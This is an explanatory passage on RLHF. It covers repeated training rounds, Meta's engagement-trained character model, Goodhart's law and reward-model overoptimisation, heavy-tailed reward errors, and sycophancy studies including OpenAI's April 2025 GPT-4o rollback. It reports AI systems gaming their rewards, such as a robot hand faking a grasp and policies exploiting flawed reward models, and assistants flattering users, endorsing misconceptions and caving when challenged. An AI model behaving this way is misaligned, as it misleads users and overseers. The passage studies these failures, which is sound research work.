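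If rewards are normally distributed, they have no maximum, and every round can gain as much as the one before. Ten rounds at β = 1/σ gain 1σ each. Each round moves the policy only half a nat from where that round started, and these distances add up to 5 nats. But the final policy is 50 nats from the first one, which is exactly what the limit requires for a gain of 10σ. Repeated rounds obey the limit, but they let a policy move far from the original while the penalty in each round stays small.

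Collecting fresh comparisons each round matters more than restarting the penalty. In the earlier example, one round at β = 3 raised the once-in-a-million brilliant comment to one answer in 2,500. With an accurate reward model, a second round would raise its share to 14%, and a third to 98%. But if raters compare two comments for each of 33,000 prompts, there is only about a 6% chance that any of them sees a comment this rare. If none does, the first round won't make such comments more common unless the reward model can recognise brilliance from lesser examples. Raters can still reward comments that are slightly better than usual, and this makes the policy write more of the comments that were previously too rare for anyone to judge. Raters in the next round then see some of those.

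Aouad and colleagues' data limit doesn't cover this process. Their proof assumes that developers choose which pairs to compare without knowing anything about the rewards, but in later rounds the policy has already learned from earlier ones. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind updated both the reward model and the policy after every 64 prompts, and used the reward model's uncertainty to choose which answers to compare. They report that with fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this method matched ordinary training on 200,000 comparisons of the base policy's answers.

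The researchers expect that, with their method, a million comparisons will be as effective as a billion without it. But they extrapolated this from much smaller datasets, using raters simulated by a reward model fitted to human feedback. Even if the projection is right, the practical effect may be modest, because with p = 0.001 the data limit rises from 3.90σ for a million comparisons to 5.39σ for a billion.

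### Fifteen rounds of training for engagement

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a Meta language model that plays AI characters for users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was to increase engagement. For each version, the team collected new conversations, had annotators choose the more engaging of two replies, fitted new reward models and trained again. The KL penalty was based on the policy's distance from a running average of the starting model and later checkpoints, so the reference point moved with the policy.

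The team released eight of the versions after the product's public launch in July 2024 and compared them with the existing version in week-long randomised tests. It measured how regularly people used the characters (breadth) and how much their users engaged with them (depth). Seven of the eight improved both. Version 11 raised depth by 18.2% and breadth by 4.5%, and version 14 raised them by 11.2% and 8.8%.

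Version 12 was the exception, with breadth barely changing and depth falling by 2.9%, even though the reward model had scored its replies above the previous version's 71% of the time on conversations from real users. Successful versions usually had a win rate between 50% and 65%. On a separate set of internal conversations, version 12's win rate was only 44%. The team concluded that it had pushed the policy into a region where the reward model was unreliable, and from then on aimed for a win rate of about 60%, which corresponds to a lead of only 0.41 points per round in the Bradley–Terry model.

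Large gains as late as the fourteenth version suggest that engagement was not close to a ceiling. These gains cannot be attributed to feedback training alone, because the team also changed its data and added image generation, which it says contributed significantly to engagement. But a developer who takes small steps and continues to collect new data can evidently keep raising a measure of engagement for well over a year.

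### Answers the base policy never gives

Training multiplies the base policy's probabilities, so an answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero, however high its reward. Best-of-n can't produce such an answer either, because it only chooses among answers drawn from the base policy.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Invisible Leash?* that the last step of a language model's calculation gives every possible next word, and therefore every finite answer, a probability above zero, unless developers cut off the unlikely words. But many good answers are so rare that no feasible amount of sampling would find one.

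Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether reinforcement learning can reach such answers. Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics, programming and puzzles. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If training only makes existing solutions more likely, the base policy should solve as many problems as the trained one when k is large enough.

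*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports this pattern and concludes that the trained models' lines of reasoning were already present in their base models. Wu and colleagues found much the same with thousands of attempts per problem. On a difficult graph-colouring task, a trained model solved 96% of problems at the first attempt and its base model 12%, but both solved all of them within 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting task, the trained model solved 28% at the first attempt and the base model 4%. After 1,024 attempts, the base model had solved 40% and the trained model only 30%.

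Wu and colleagues also found that one trained model solved 48 problems that its base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model could solve. When they added up the results across benchmarks, losses exceeded gains for every model they tested.

Other studies have found clearer gains. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used a family of artificial programming puzzles on which the starting model failed every test problem in 128 attempts. After training in stages, the model solved all of them. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), a model that reads images never solved the harder mazes in up to 512 attempts, but after training it solved about 10% of those with two turns. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found both gains and losses in the same training runs. The model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed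 256 times, but as training continued it stopped solving others, and these losses increasingly offset the gains.

These results conflict less than they seem to. A model that fails a problem 128 times in a row could still solve it up to about 2% of the time, and training can raise that rate. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that training first favours steps that are already likely, which narrows the range of solutions, but can shift towards unlikely but useful steps if it continues for long enough. Training can also combine skills learned on easier problems into solutions that the base model would almost never have produced by chance.

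Training can usually improve a quality like interestingness even when every comment is mediocre, because raters can still prefer one to another. A program that only marks answers right or wrong gives training nothing to work with when every attempt fails. But a reward model may score a very unusual comment wrongly, whereas a correct proof remains correct however unusual it is.

Developers can also train a model on answers from outside it. Wu and colleagues trained one model in two ways on the same mathematics dataset. Imitating worked solutions maintained or increased the number of problems the model could solve on all six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) combines the two approaches by giving the model guidance from a teacher on problems at or beyond the edge of its ability, then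 using reinforcement learning to consolidate what it has learned. This improved results at the first attempt and over 256 attempts. Meta did something similar for engagement. The models it released had 70 billion parameters, but the replies it trained them to imitate could also come from versions with 405 billion.

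## When a higher score stops meaning a better answer

Premise 3 is that a higher reward means people perceive more of the quality. This did not hold for RLHF on cartoon captions or for version 12 of Meta's engagement model, where the reward rose but the results got worse.

These are examples of Goodhart's law, named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who argued in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. In feedback training, the regularity is the link between the reward and the quality of the answers. The reward is a proxy, a quantity that developers optimise in place of the one they want.

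### Four ways a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. A reward model's score for a comment on a poem depends partly on how interesting the comment is and partly on error. The highest-scoring of 1,000 comments is probably interesting, but its score probably also includes a favourable error, so the comment is less interesting than its score implies.

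Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes the proxy outside the range in which it tracked the goal. Suppose raters compared curt comments with friendly ones and usually chose the friendly ones. The reward model may then learn that more warmth is always better and give its highest score to a comment that calls a limerick the finest poem in English. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply with little warning.

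Causal Goodhart occurs when developers change something that accompanies the quality they want but doesn't produce it. Interesting comments tend to start long conversations, so conversation length is a reasonable measure of interest while nobody is trying to increase it. But an assistant that ends every comment with a question will get longer conversations even if its comments are no more interesting.

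In adversarial Goodhart, someone with different goals exploits the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a possibly untrue story that British authorities in India offered a reward for dead cobras, so people bred them. If a company pays annotators for each comparison, some may save time by picking whichever comment opens with a compliment. The reward model would then learn to favour flattery, even though no careful reader had asked for it.

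### How much of the gain is real

The effect of pure noise is easy to calculate. Suppose the reward is a comment's quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that the expected quality of a comment with a given reward is:

expected quality = average quality + s × (reward − average reward)

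Here s is the variance of quality divided by the total variance of quality and error. If quality and error have equal variance, s is 1/2, so half of the apparent gain is real.

For example, if quality and error each have a standard deviation of 1, the reward has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. Best-of-1,000 raises a normally distributed reward by 3.24 standard deviations, which is 4.58 points here. Quality rises by 2.29 points. A perfect reward model would achieve the same improvement with fewer than 60 draws.

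If the error has three times the variance of quality, only a quarter of the gain in reward reflects better quality. Quality still rises whenever the reward does, so this kind of noise makes training less efficient but not harmful. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post, objects that the regressional form doesn't seem to be what Goodhart's law was originally about. The calculation supports this objection, since the measure remains useful however hard developers optimise it.

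### The rise and fall of the true reward

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to measure how quality changes as training raises a reward. This takes a very large number of judgements, which would have been expensive to collect from people. They instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, originally built for InstructGPT, and treated its score as the true reward.

This model judged pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of its choices. They then optimised a language model against each small reward model, with either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the true reward. The true reward at first rose with the small model's score, then levelled off and fell while that score kept rising. This last stage is called overoptimisation.

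The curves followed simple formulas. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, and the base policy's average true reward is zero, then:

best-of-n: true reward = d(a − c × d)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d(a − c × ln d)

The number a sets how quickly the true reward rises at first, and c sets how quickly the gains disappear. Both depend on the method and the reward model. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the base policy, because its slope there is infinite.

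Gao and colleagues attribute the shortfall in a mainly to noise, and c mainly to extremal Goodhart. In the equal-variance example, σ is √2, so the limit σ√(2K) allows the reward to rise by at most 2d. Half of this rise is real, so quality can rise by at most d, which corresponds to a = 1 and c = 0. The last column of the table shows the result if c is 0.25 instead.

| Answers drawn (n) | K (nats) | d | Limit on reward gain | Limit on quality gain, noise only | Quality gain if c = 0.25 |
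|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 148 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 0 |

Quality peaks at d = 2 and returns to its starting level at d = 4. The best of 24 million comments would then be no better on average than a single draw, despite its very high score.

With reinforcement learning, the decline is more gradual because ln d grows more slowly than d. Reinforcement learning also requires much more divergence to achieve a given improvement, so Gao and colleagues advise against using K to compare the two methods. When they compared the methods at equal proxy scores, reinforcement learning reached a higher peak in true reward.

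One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, a small reward model scored "A sponge" highest, and its true reward was 0.48. Out of 100, it chose an answer about a tornado, which it scored much higher than the sponge but which had a true reward of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it chose a pothole, with a true reward of 0.55. The 6-billion-parameter model also scored the pothole above the sponge, though few people would agree. Results for a single question are erratic, and the clean curves appear only in averages over many questions.

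### What moves the peak

Larger reward models were more robust. As their size increased, c fell smoothly and the highest true reward rose. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and training on the same comparisons four times made no difference.

Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one didn't overoptimise sooner. It started with better answers and gained less from training, but its true reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

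In this experiment, the KL penalty acted like early stopping. It made training settle at a smaller divergence, which depended on the penalty's strength β, but it didn't change the true reward at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

They also warn against extrapolating their results to more capable systems, which might deliberately manipulate their own reward. This is called adversarial Goodhart, and they considered their 2022 models too weak for it.

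### The same pattern without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether this prevents overoptimisation. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using direct preference optimisation and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human ones.

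As the permitted divergence grew, win rates again rose and then fell. Under weak penalties, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs peaked within the first quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model began to deteriorate almost immediately, while the largest declined little or not at all when trained with IPO. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d, as in their best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well.

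Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to the comparisons, which leave much of the policy's behaviour undetermined. For example, a policy might be able to give three comments on a poem, A, B and C, when the data contain only two comparisons. One rater preferred A to B, and another preferred B to A. Direct preference optimisation only requires that training treat A and B alike. A policy that gives each of them half the time meets this requirement, but so does one that almost always gives C, which nobody has rated. For long answers, unrated possibilities vastly outnumber rated ones.

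Excessive length is a well-known symptom of over-optimisation, because raters often prefer longer answers. A length penalty changed the win-rate curve but didn't stop the decline, so the policy must have been exploiting other features too.

### Errors with heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that if a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can get an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the base policy, with no improvement in quality. Errors are heavy-tailed if very large ones, though rare, become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution.

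For example, suppose the chance that a comment's error exceeds t points is 1/t³. One comment in a billion then has an error above 1,000. If training makes such comments 1% of all answers, the average reward rises by about 15 points, but the KL divergence is only 0.15 nats because the other 99% of answers stay the same. Giving one user in 100,000 a comment with an error above a million would also add about 15 points, with a KL divergence of about 0.0003 nats. Raising a normally distributed reward by 15 standard deviations requires more than 110 nats.

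Such a comment might be a string of nonsense characters on which the reward model malfunctions. Almost every user would get the same comment as before, but the developers would see an enormous increase in reward. The KL penalty wouldn't prevent this, because it is tiny for a policy that changes so few answers.

Light-tailed errors are much less dangerous. Kwa and colleagues show that if these errors are also independent of quality, and quality has no maximum, stronger optimisation can raise quality without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the goal and the measure.

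Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see which case is realistic. The scores looked roughly normally distributed for ordinary text, though the evidence for random sequences of word fragments was ambiguous on the larger model. They also searched for text with an extremely high score. If a policy produced their highest-scoring text 1% of the time, its divergence would be about 13 nats and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03 points. This is reassuring about those two models, but the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts.

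If errors are usually light-tailed, heavy tails can't explain why the true reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiment. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors there depended on quality, so that answers with large favourable errors also tended to be bad. Even errors that average zero at every level of quality can cause problems. For example, a reward model might score excellent and terrible comments exactly but make large errors in both directions on ordinary ones. The very highest scores would then go almost entirely to overrated ordinary comments, because these are far more common than comments good enough to deserve such scores.

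Lambert's textbook describes overoptimisation as unavoidable when the reward comes from a learned model. In theory, if the model's errors were independent and light-tailed, they would only slow improvement. But the curves measured by Gao and colleagues and by Rafailov and colleagues suggest that the errors in practice often don't meet those conditions.

### Later experiments

Later research has mostly confirmed the pattern. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes it as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

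In most of these experiments an AI judge supplies the true reward, but there is some evidence from human judgements too. Lambert's textbook describes an experiment by Bai and colleagues (2022) that split a set of preference data in two, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a policy against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other.

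The main revision concerns how to choose a reward model. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that reward models that predict held-out comparisons equally well are equally robust to optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found that a more accurate reward model can produce a worse policy. Its task was writing stories, which tests interestingness much more directly than summarising posts does.

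The true reward came from a 32-billion-parameter model trained on readers' votes from LitBench. It agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs of stories. Smaller judges were then trained to predict its verdicts. Some named the better story immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size.

Each judge was then used to train a policy. The policy wrote two new stories for each prompt, the judge picked one, and direct preference optimisation updated the policy. In seven of eight matched settings, the judges that answered immediately produced policies with a higher peak rating from the 32-billion-parameter model.

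One reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters agreed with the large model on 83% of human-written pairs. The policy it trained reached an Elo rating (a score based on wins and losses, as in chess) of 803, then fell to 501 by the end of the run. A policy trained by an off-the-shelf version of the same judge was rated 542 at that point, although that version agreed with the large model only 60% of the time. Partly trained reasoning judges could also produce better policies than fully trained ones.

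The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so this comparison doesn't show that reasoning itself is harmful. A smaller follow-up with a different model as the final judge was inconclusive, and nobody has shown that the 32-billion-parameter model's ratings match human opinion of these machine-written stories. But a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of human-written stories is evidently a poor guide to how it will score the stories a policy learns to write. Larger judges helped, even when they were larger than the policy they were training.

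### What fresh ratings can correct

Developers can correct many of a reward model's errors by collecting new human ratings. Suppose a reward model overvalues exclamation marks, and the assistant trained with it fills its comments on poems with them. If raters prefer calmer comments to these, the next reward model, trained on those ratings, will score exclamation marks lower.

Gao and colleagues estimate how much this helps. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. Every round then contributes (d/k) × (a − c × ln(d/k)) to the true reward, and adding up the k rounds gives:

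true reward = d(a − c × ln d + c × ln k)

Using k rounds instead of one improves the result by c × d × ln k. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds about 0.69 × c × d, so eight rounds add 2.08 × c × d. Fresh ratings don't change a, so the losses from ordinary noise remain. The calculation assumes that a and c stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, which Gao and colleagues had not tested over repeated rounds.

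With a fixed reward model, premise 3 holds only up to a point, but regularly collecting new comparisons can move that point much further out. Meta collects new conversations for each version and aims for modest win rates, which is consistent with this.

What raters choose can also differ from what is good for the user, and collecting new ratings doesn't fix this. Gao and colleagues point out that people may choose an answer that only appears to match what they want. They cite a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. Collecting more ratings from people who saw the same misleading view would have reinforced the trick. Gao and colleagues' experiment couldn't detect this kind of failure because it treated the 6-billion-parameter model's score as the truth, even when that score was implausible.

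If raters prefer pure praise to a mixed review of a poem, a perfect reward model will predict this, and each new round of comparisons will confirm it. Premise 3 will be true, since the praise is as appealing as the reward model predicts. Better reward models and more data would only let training go further toward praise. Collecting feedback from users instead of paid annotators would remove one source of error, because the two groups may want different things. But a poet who gives a comment a thumbs-up is recording how she felt when she read it, before she can know whether it will help her write a better poem.

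## Why training on approval can produce flattery

Training on approval can make flattery more or less common. The usual explanation of flattery is that people like to hear that they are right, and training gives them more of what they like. But raters often prefer a correction.

### Agreement, praise and validation

Researchers usually call flattery sycophancy. An assistant can flatter a user about what she believes, makes or does. Suppose she says her poem borrows a line from Sylvia Plath, when the line is by John Donne. If the assistant discusses the debt to Plath, it agrees with a false claim. If it calls a clumsy poem ready for publication, it gives unearned praise. If she has sent a furious email to a magazine that rejected the poem, and the assistant tells her she was right to stand up for herself, it validates her conduct.

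An assistant can do one of these without the others. It might correct the attribution to Plath while still calling the user a wonderful poet. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) treats agreement and praise as separate behaviours, so a developer who reduces one can't assume the other has gone. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) reports that most excessive praise exaggerates the quality of what users have produced, as with the clumsy poem.

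Courtesy affects how an assistant delivers a judgement. A courteous assistant might start with a poem's best image and criticise the poem gently, but the poet would still learn that the last stanza doesn't work. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) treats fitting in with the user as sycophancy once it starts to damage the integrity of what the assistant tells her.

Agreement is often justified too. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts it as appropriate when the user's claim is valid, her preference is genuine, or her experience deserves acknowledgement. An assistant isn't flattering the poet if it accepts that she prefers free verse or that the rejection hurt.

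Unearned praise is the hardest of the three to measure, because there are no agreed correct ratings of poems to check it against. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* doesn't try to separate genuine praise from sycophantic praise. One way to measure sycophantic praise is to keep the poem the same and change only what the user says about it.

### What raters and reward models prefer

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, used this method on five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. They asked for comments on poems, arguments and solutions to mathematics problems, then repeated each request with a remark that the user really liked, disliked, had written or had not written the text. The assistants were more positive when users said they liked or had written the text, and more negative when users said they disliked it. The researchers measured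 only which of two comments was more positive, so some of the difference may have been courtesy towards an author.

That excuse applies less to their other tests. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions. GPT-4 was the most resistant of the five but still admitted to mistakes on 42%. The assistants also went along with false attributions of famous poems, although each could name the true poet when asked directly.

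All five assistants had been trained partly on human feedback, so the researchers examined human feedback for a cause. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset of human comparisons and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from these features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed the chance that raters preferred an answer by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

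In a more direct test, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user stated one and asked for a comment. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive endorsement of the misconception higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers without internet access also mostly preferred the explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

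These crowd workers were judging answers to somebody else's mistake, so their own pride was not at stake. Many couldn't tell which answer was true, and the answers endorsing the mistake were unusually convincing because the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 attempts. Raters can therefore reward agreement even if they don't like flattery.

Training had mixed effects on sycophancy. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the assistant's feedback became more biased towards the user's opinion, and it repeated more of the user's mistakes about who wrote a poem. But when the researchers used the same reward model to choose among up to 32 responses from another model, the chosen responses repeated fewer of these mistakes and were less swayed by the user's beliefs about factual questions. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning, so earlier stages of training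 must contribute to it.

### When training amplifies agreement

Shapira and colleagues explain how optimisation can push in either direction. They divide the possible answers to a prompt into those that agree with the user's false claim and those that don't. If we take the formula for the ideal policy, add up the probabilities in each group and divide one total by the other, Z cancels out, leaving:

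new odds of agreement = old odds × (average of e^(β × reward) over agreeing answers) / (average of e^(β × reward) over the other answers)

Both averages weight answers by their base probabilities. Training increases agreement exactly when the first average is larger than the second, that is, when agreeing answers are overrepresented among the base policy's high-reward answers. The same formula applies to unearned praise and to any other behaviour that an answer either shows or doesn't. A similar result holds for best-of-n.

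In the simplest case, every agreeing answer scores one point more than every other answer, and training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^β. The table shows how often the assistant agrees after training if it agreed 30% of the time before. It also shows what happens if agreeing answers score one point less, or if they score one point more but the assistant agreed only one time in a million before training.

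| β | One point more, starting at 30% | One point less, starting at 30% | One point more, starting at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 54% | 14% | 0.0003% |
| 2 | 76% | 5% | 0.0007% |
| 5 | 98% | 0.3% | 0.015% |

An assistant that initially agrees once in a million times would need a β of about 13.8 to agree half the time, because e^13.8 is about a million. Shapira and colleagues note that training has almost nothing to amplify when the base policy is confident of its answer whatever the user believes. Training will therefore shift a model that is confident about Donne's authorship less than one that is unsure. It can more easily produce flattery about a clumsy poem, because a base policy is likely to produce some praise for almost any poem.

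If rewards vary within a group, the highest scores matter more as training gets heavier (larger β). Suppose agreeing answers always score 1, while corrections usually score 0, but one in a hundred explains the mistake so well that it scores 3. Agreement has the higher average reward, and training at β = 1 raises the share of agreeing answers from 30% to 49%. But the share is only 39% at β = 2 and 9.5% at β = 3, because heavier training increasingly favours the excellent corrections. The opposite can happen if a few very persuasive flattering answers outscore everything else. A developer who tests an assistant after light training therefore can't assume that heavier training will move it in the same direction.

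### From raters' choices to the reward

Optimisation only amplifies differences in reward that already exist. Shapira and colleagues trace the difference to comparisons in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects her. If raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model and the developers have unlimited data, the gap in average reward between the agreeing and correcting answers equals the average, over these pairs, of the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the agreeing answer. For example, if raters choose the agreeing answer 73% of the time in every pair, the gap is one point, as in the first column of the table.

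Agreement can win most comparisons with corrections and still have a lower average reward. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, but the tenth is absurd and wins only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average reward is 0.09 points lower. Very weak training would make agreement slightly rarer. But by β = 1, the absurd answers have almost disappeared, the plausible ones have become more common, and agreement has risen from 30% to 37% of answers.

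Raters may prefer whichever response agrees with the user, such as a defence of free verse when the user loves it and an attack on it when she hates it. A developer can't remove this bias by including equal numbers of both kinds of user in the dataset, because the reward model can learn from both that raters prefer agreement.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. Raters may choose the answer that seems kinder or spares the user embarrassment, even when they don't share the user's belief. Or they may hold the same mistaken belief and prefer the answer that confirms it. If the second reason is important, the bias should be strongest when people rate replies to their own prompts, because they are then judging corrections of their own mistakes. The researchers conjectured this but didn't test it. It matters in practice because ordinary users who give a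 thumbs-up are rating replies to their own prompts.

### How often the reward favours agreement

Shapira and colleagues measured how common such reward gaps are, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the assistant's reply. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

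The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on about 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models, so a larger reward model didn't help within this size range. The researchers then applied best-of-n sampling to answers from a separate policy. Drawing more answers increased agreement on the prompts where the reward favoured it and reduced agreement on the others.

These results are better evidence for the predicted direction of the effect than for the exact percentage. The instructions produced answers that may have differed in tone as well as accuracy, so a reward model might have rewarded an encouraging style rather than agreement itself. Some of the prompts are also odd tests of accuracy, such as one in which the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue. The theory assumes unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, which real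 training lacks, and the errors that cause overoptimisation could change the outcome.

With such a split between prompts, the average rate of agreement can stay fairly steady while the assistant's behaviour changes greatly within each group. Suppose agreement scores one point more than disagreement on 35% of prompts and one point less on the rest, and the base policy agrees 30% of the time on every prompt. Overall agreement is 28% at β = 1, 30% at β = 2 and 35% at β = 5. But at β = 5 the assistant agrees 98% of the time on the first group of prompts and almost never on the others. A developer who looked only at the average would see little change, even though the assistant would flatter users whose questions mostly fall into the first group.

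### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed system is an update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

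OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for things such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy once they were combined. The company believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user clicks can favour agreeable answers.

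A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose agreement scores one point lower than a correction on the primary signal and two points higher on clicks. If clicks have 30% of the weight, agreement scores 0.1 points lower overall, and training at β = 5 reduces it from 30% of answers to 21%. If clicks have 40%, agreement scores 0.2 points higher, and the same training raises it from 30% to 54%. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI's accounts don't give the real weights.

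OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and in A/B tests, which compare versions on real users, the small group who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy specifically. None of the evaluations that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

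By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, which had made answers "overly supportive but disingenuous".

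The A/B tests were a poor check because, like the new reward signal, they recorded how users reacted to answers soon after reading them. A model that had learned to win immediate approval would do well on both. Premise 3 of the argument held, since a higher reward did go with more approval from users, but the update still failed.

The episode doesn't show how much the clicks contributed, because OpenAI changed several things together and has given no results for a version without the new signal. The evidence is OpenAI's own explanation of its mistake, published within days.

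### Is flattery built into preference data?

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that training on preference comparisons teaches models to flatter. When a rater picks the better of two answers, her single choice reflects accuracy, tone, detail and much else. Agreement with the user tends to accompany perceived quality, so it still shows up in these choices, and a model trained on them learns to agree. Cheng concludes that no amount of preference data can solve the problem, and recommends training on what people reject instead. The paper presents no new experiments.

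Cheng is right that more comparisons of the same kind won't remove a bias. But the claim is about preference data in general, and the direction of the bias varies between datasets. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used an AI grader to score how far answers agreed with users in three sets of human comparisons. For HH-RLHF, which Sharma and colleagues analysed, Anthropic asked crowd workers to judge answers as if they had written the requests themselves. Chatbot Arena collects votes from visitors to a public website. Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

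| Type of claim by the user | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about her own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Unverifiable, about her own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement concerns valid claims, where agreement is appropriate. The large figure for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena fits the conjecture about people who rate replies to their own prompts, but the datasets differ in too many other ways for this comparison to test it. Community Alignment's annotators leaned slightly against agreement with invalid and unverifiable claims, which suggests that preference data don't always favour flattery.

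Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the overall preference for agreement as weak, but strong optimisation would still magnify it. In HH-RLHF, when one answer agreed with the user more than the other, raters chose it 59% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.35 points. If every answer either agreed with the user or did not, training at β = 5 would raise agreement from 30% to 72%. Some of that agreement would be justified, but a reward model trained mainly on valid claims might also reward agreement with false ones.

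Raters can also favour some kinds of validation and not others. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language than the rejected ones, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. Accepting that framing is arguably the more harmful habit when someone describes a quarrel from her own side.

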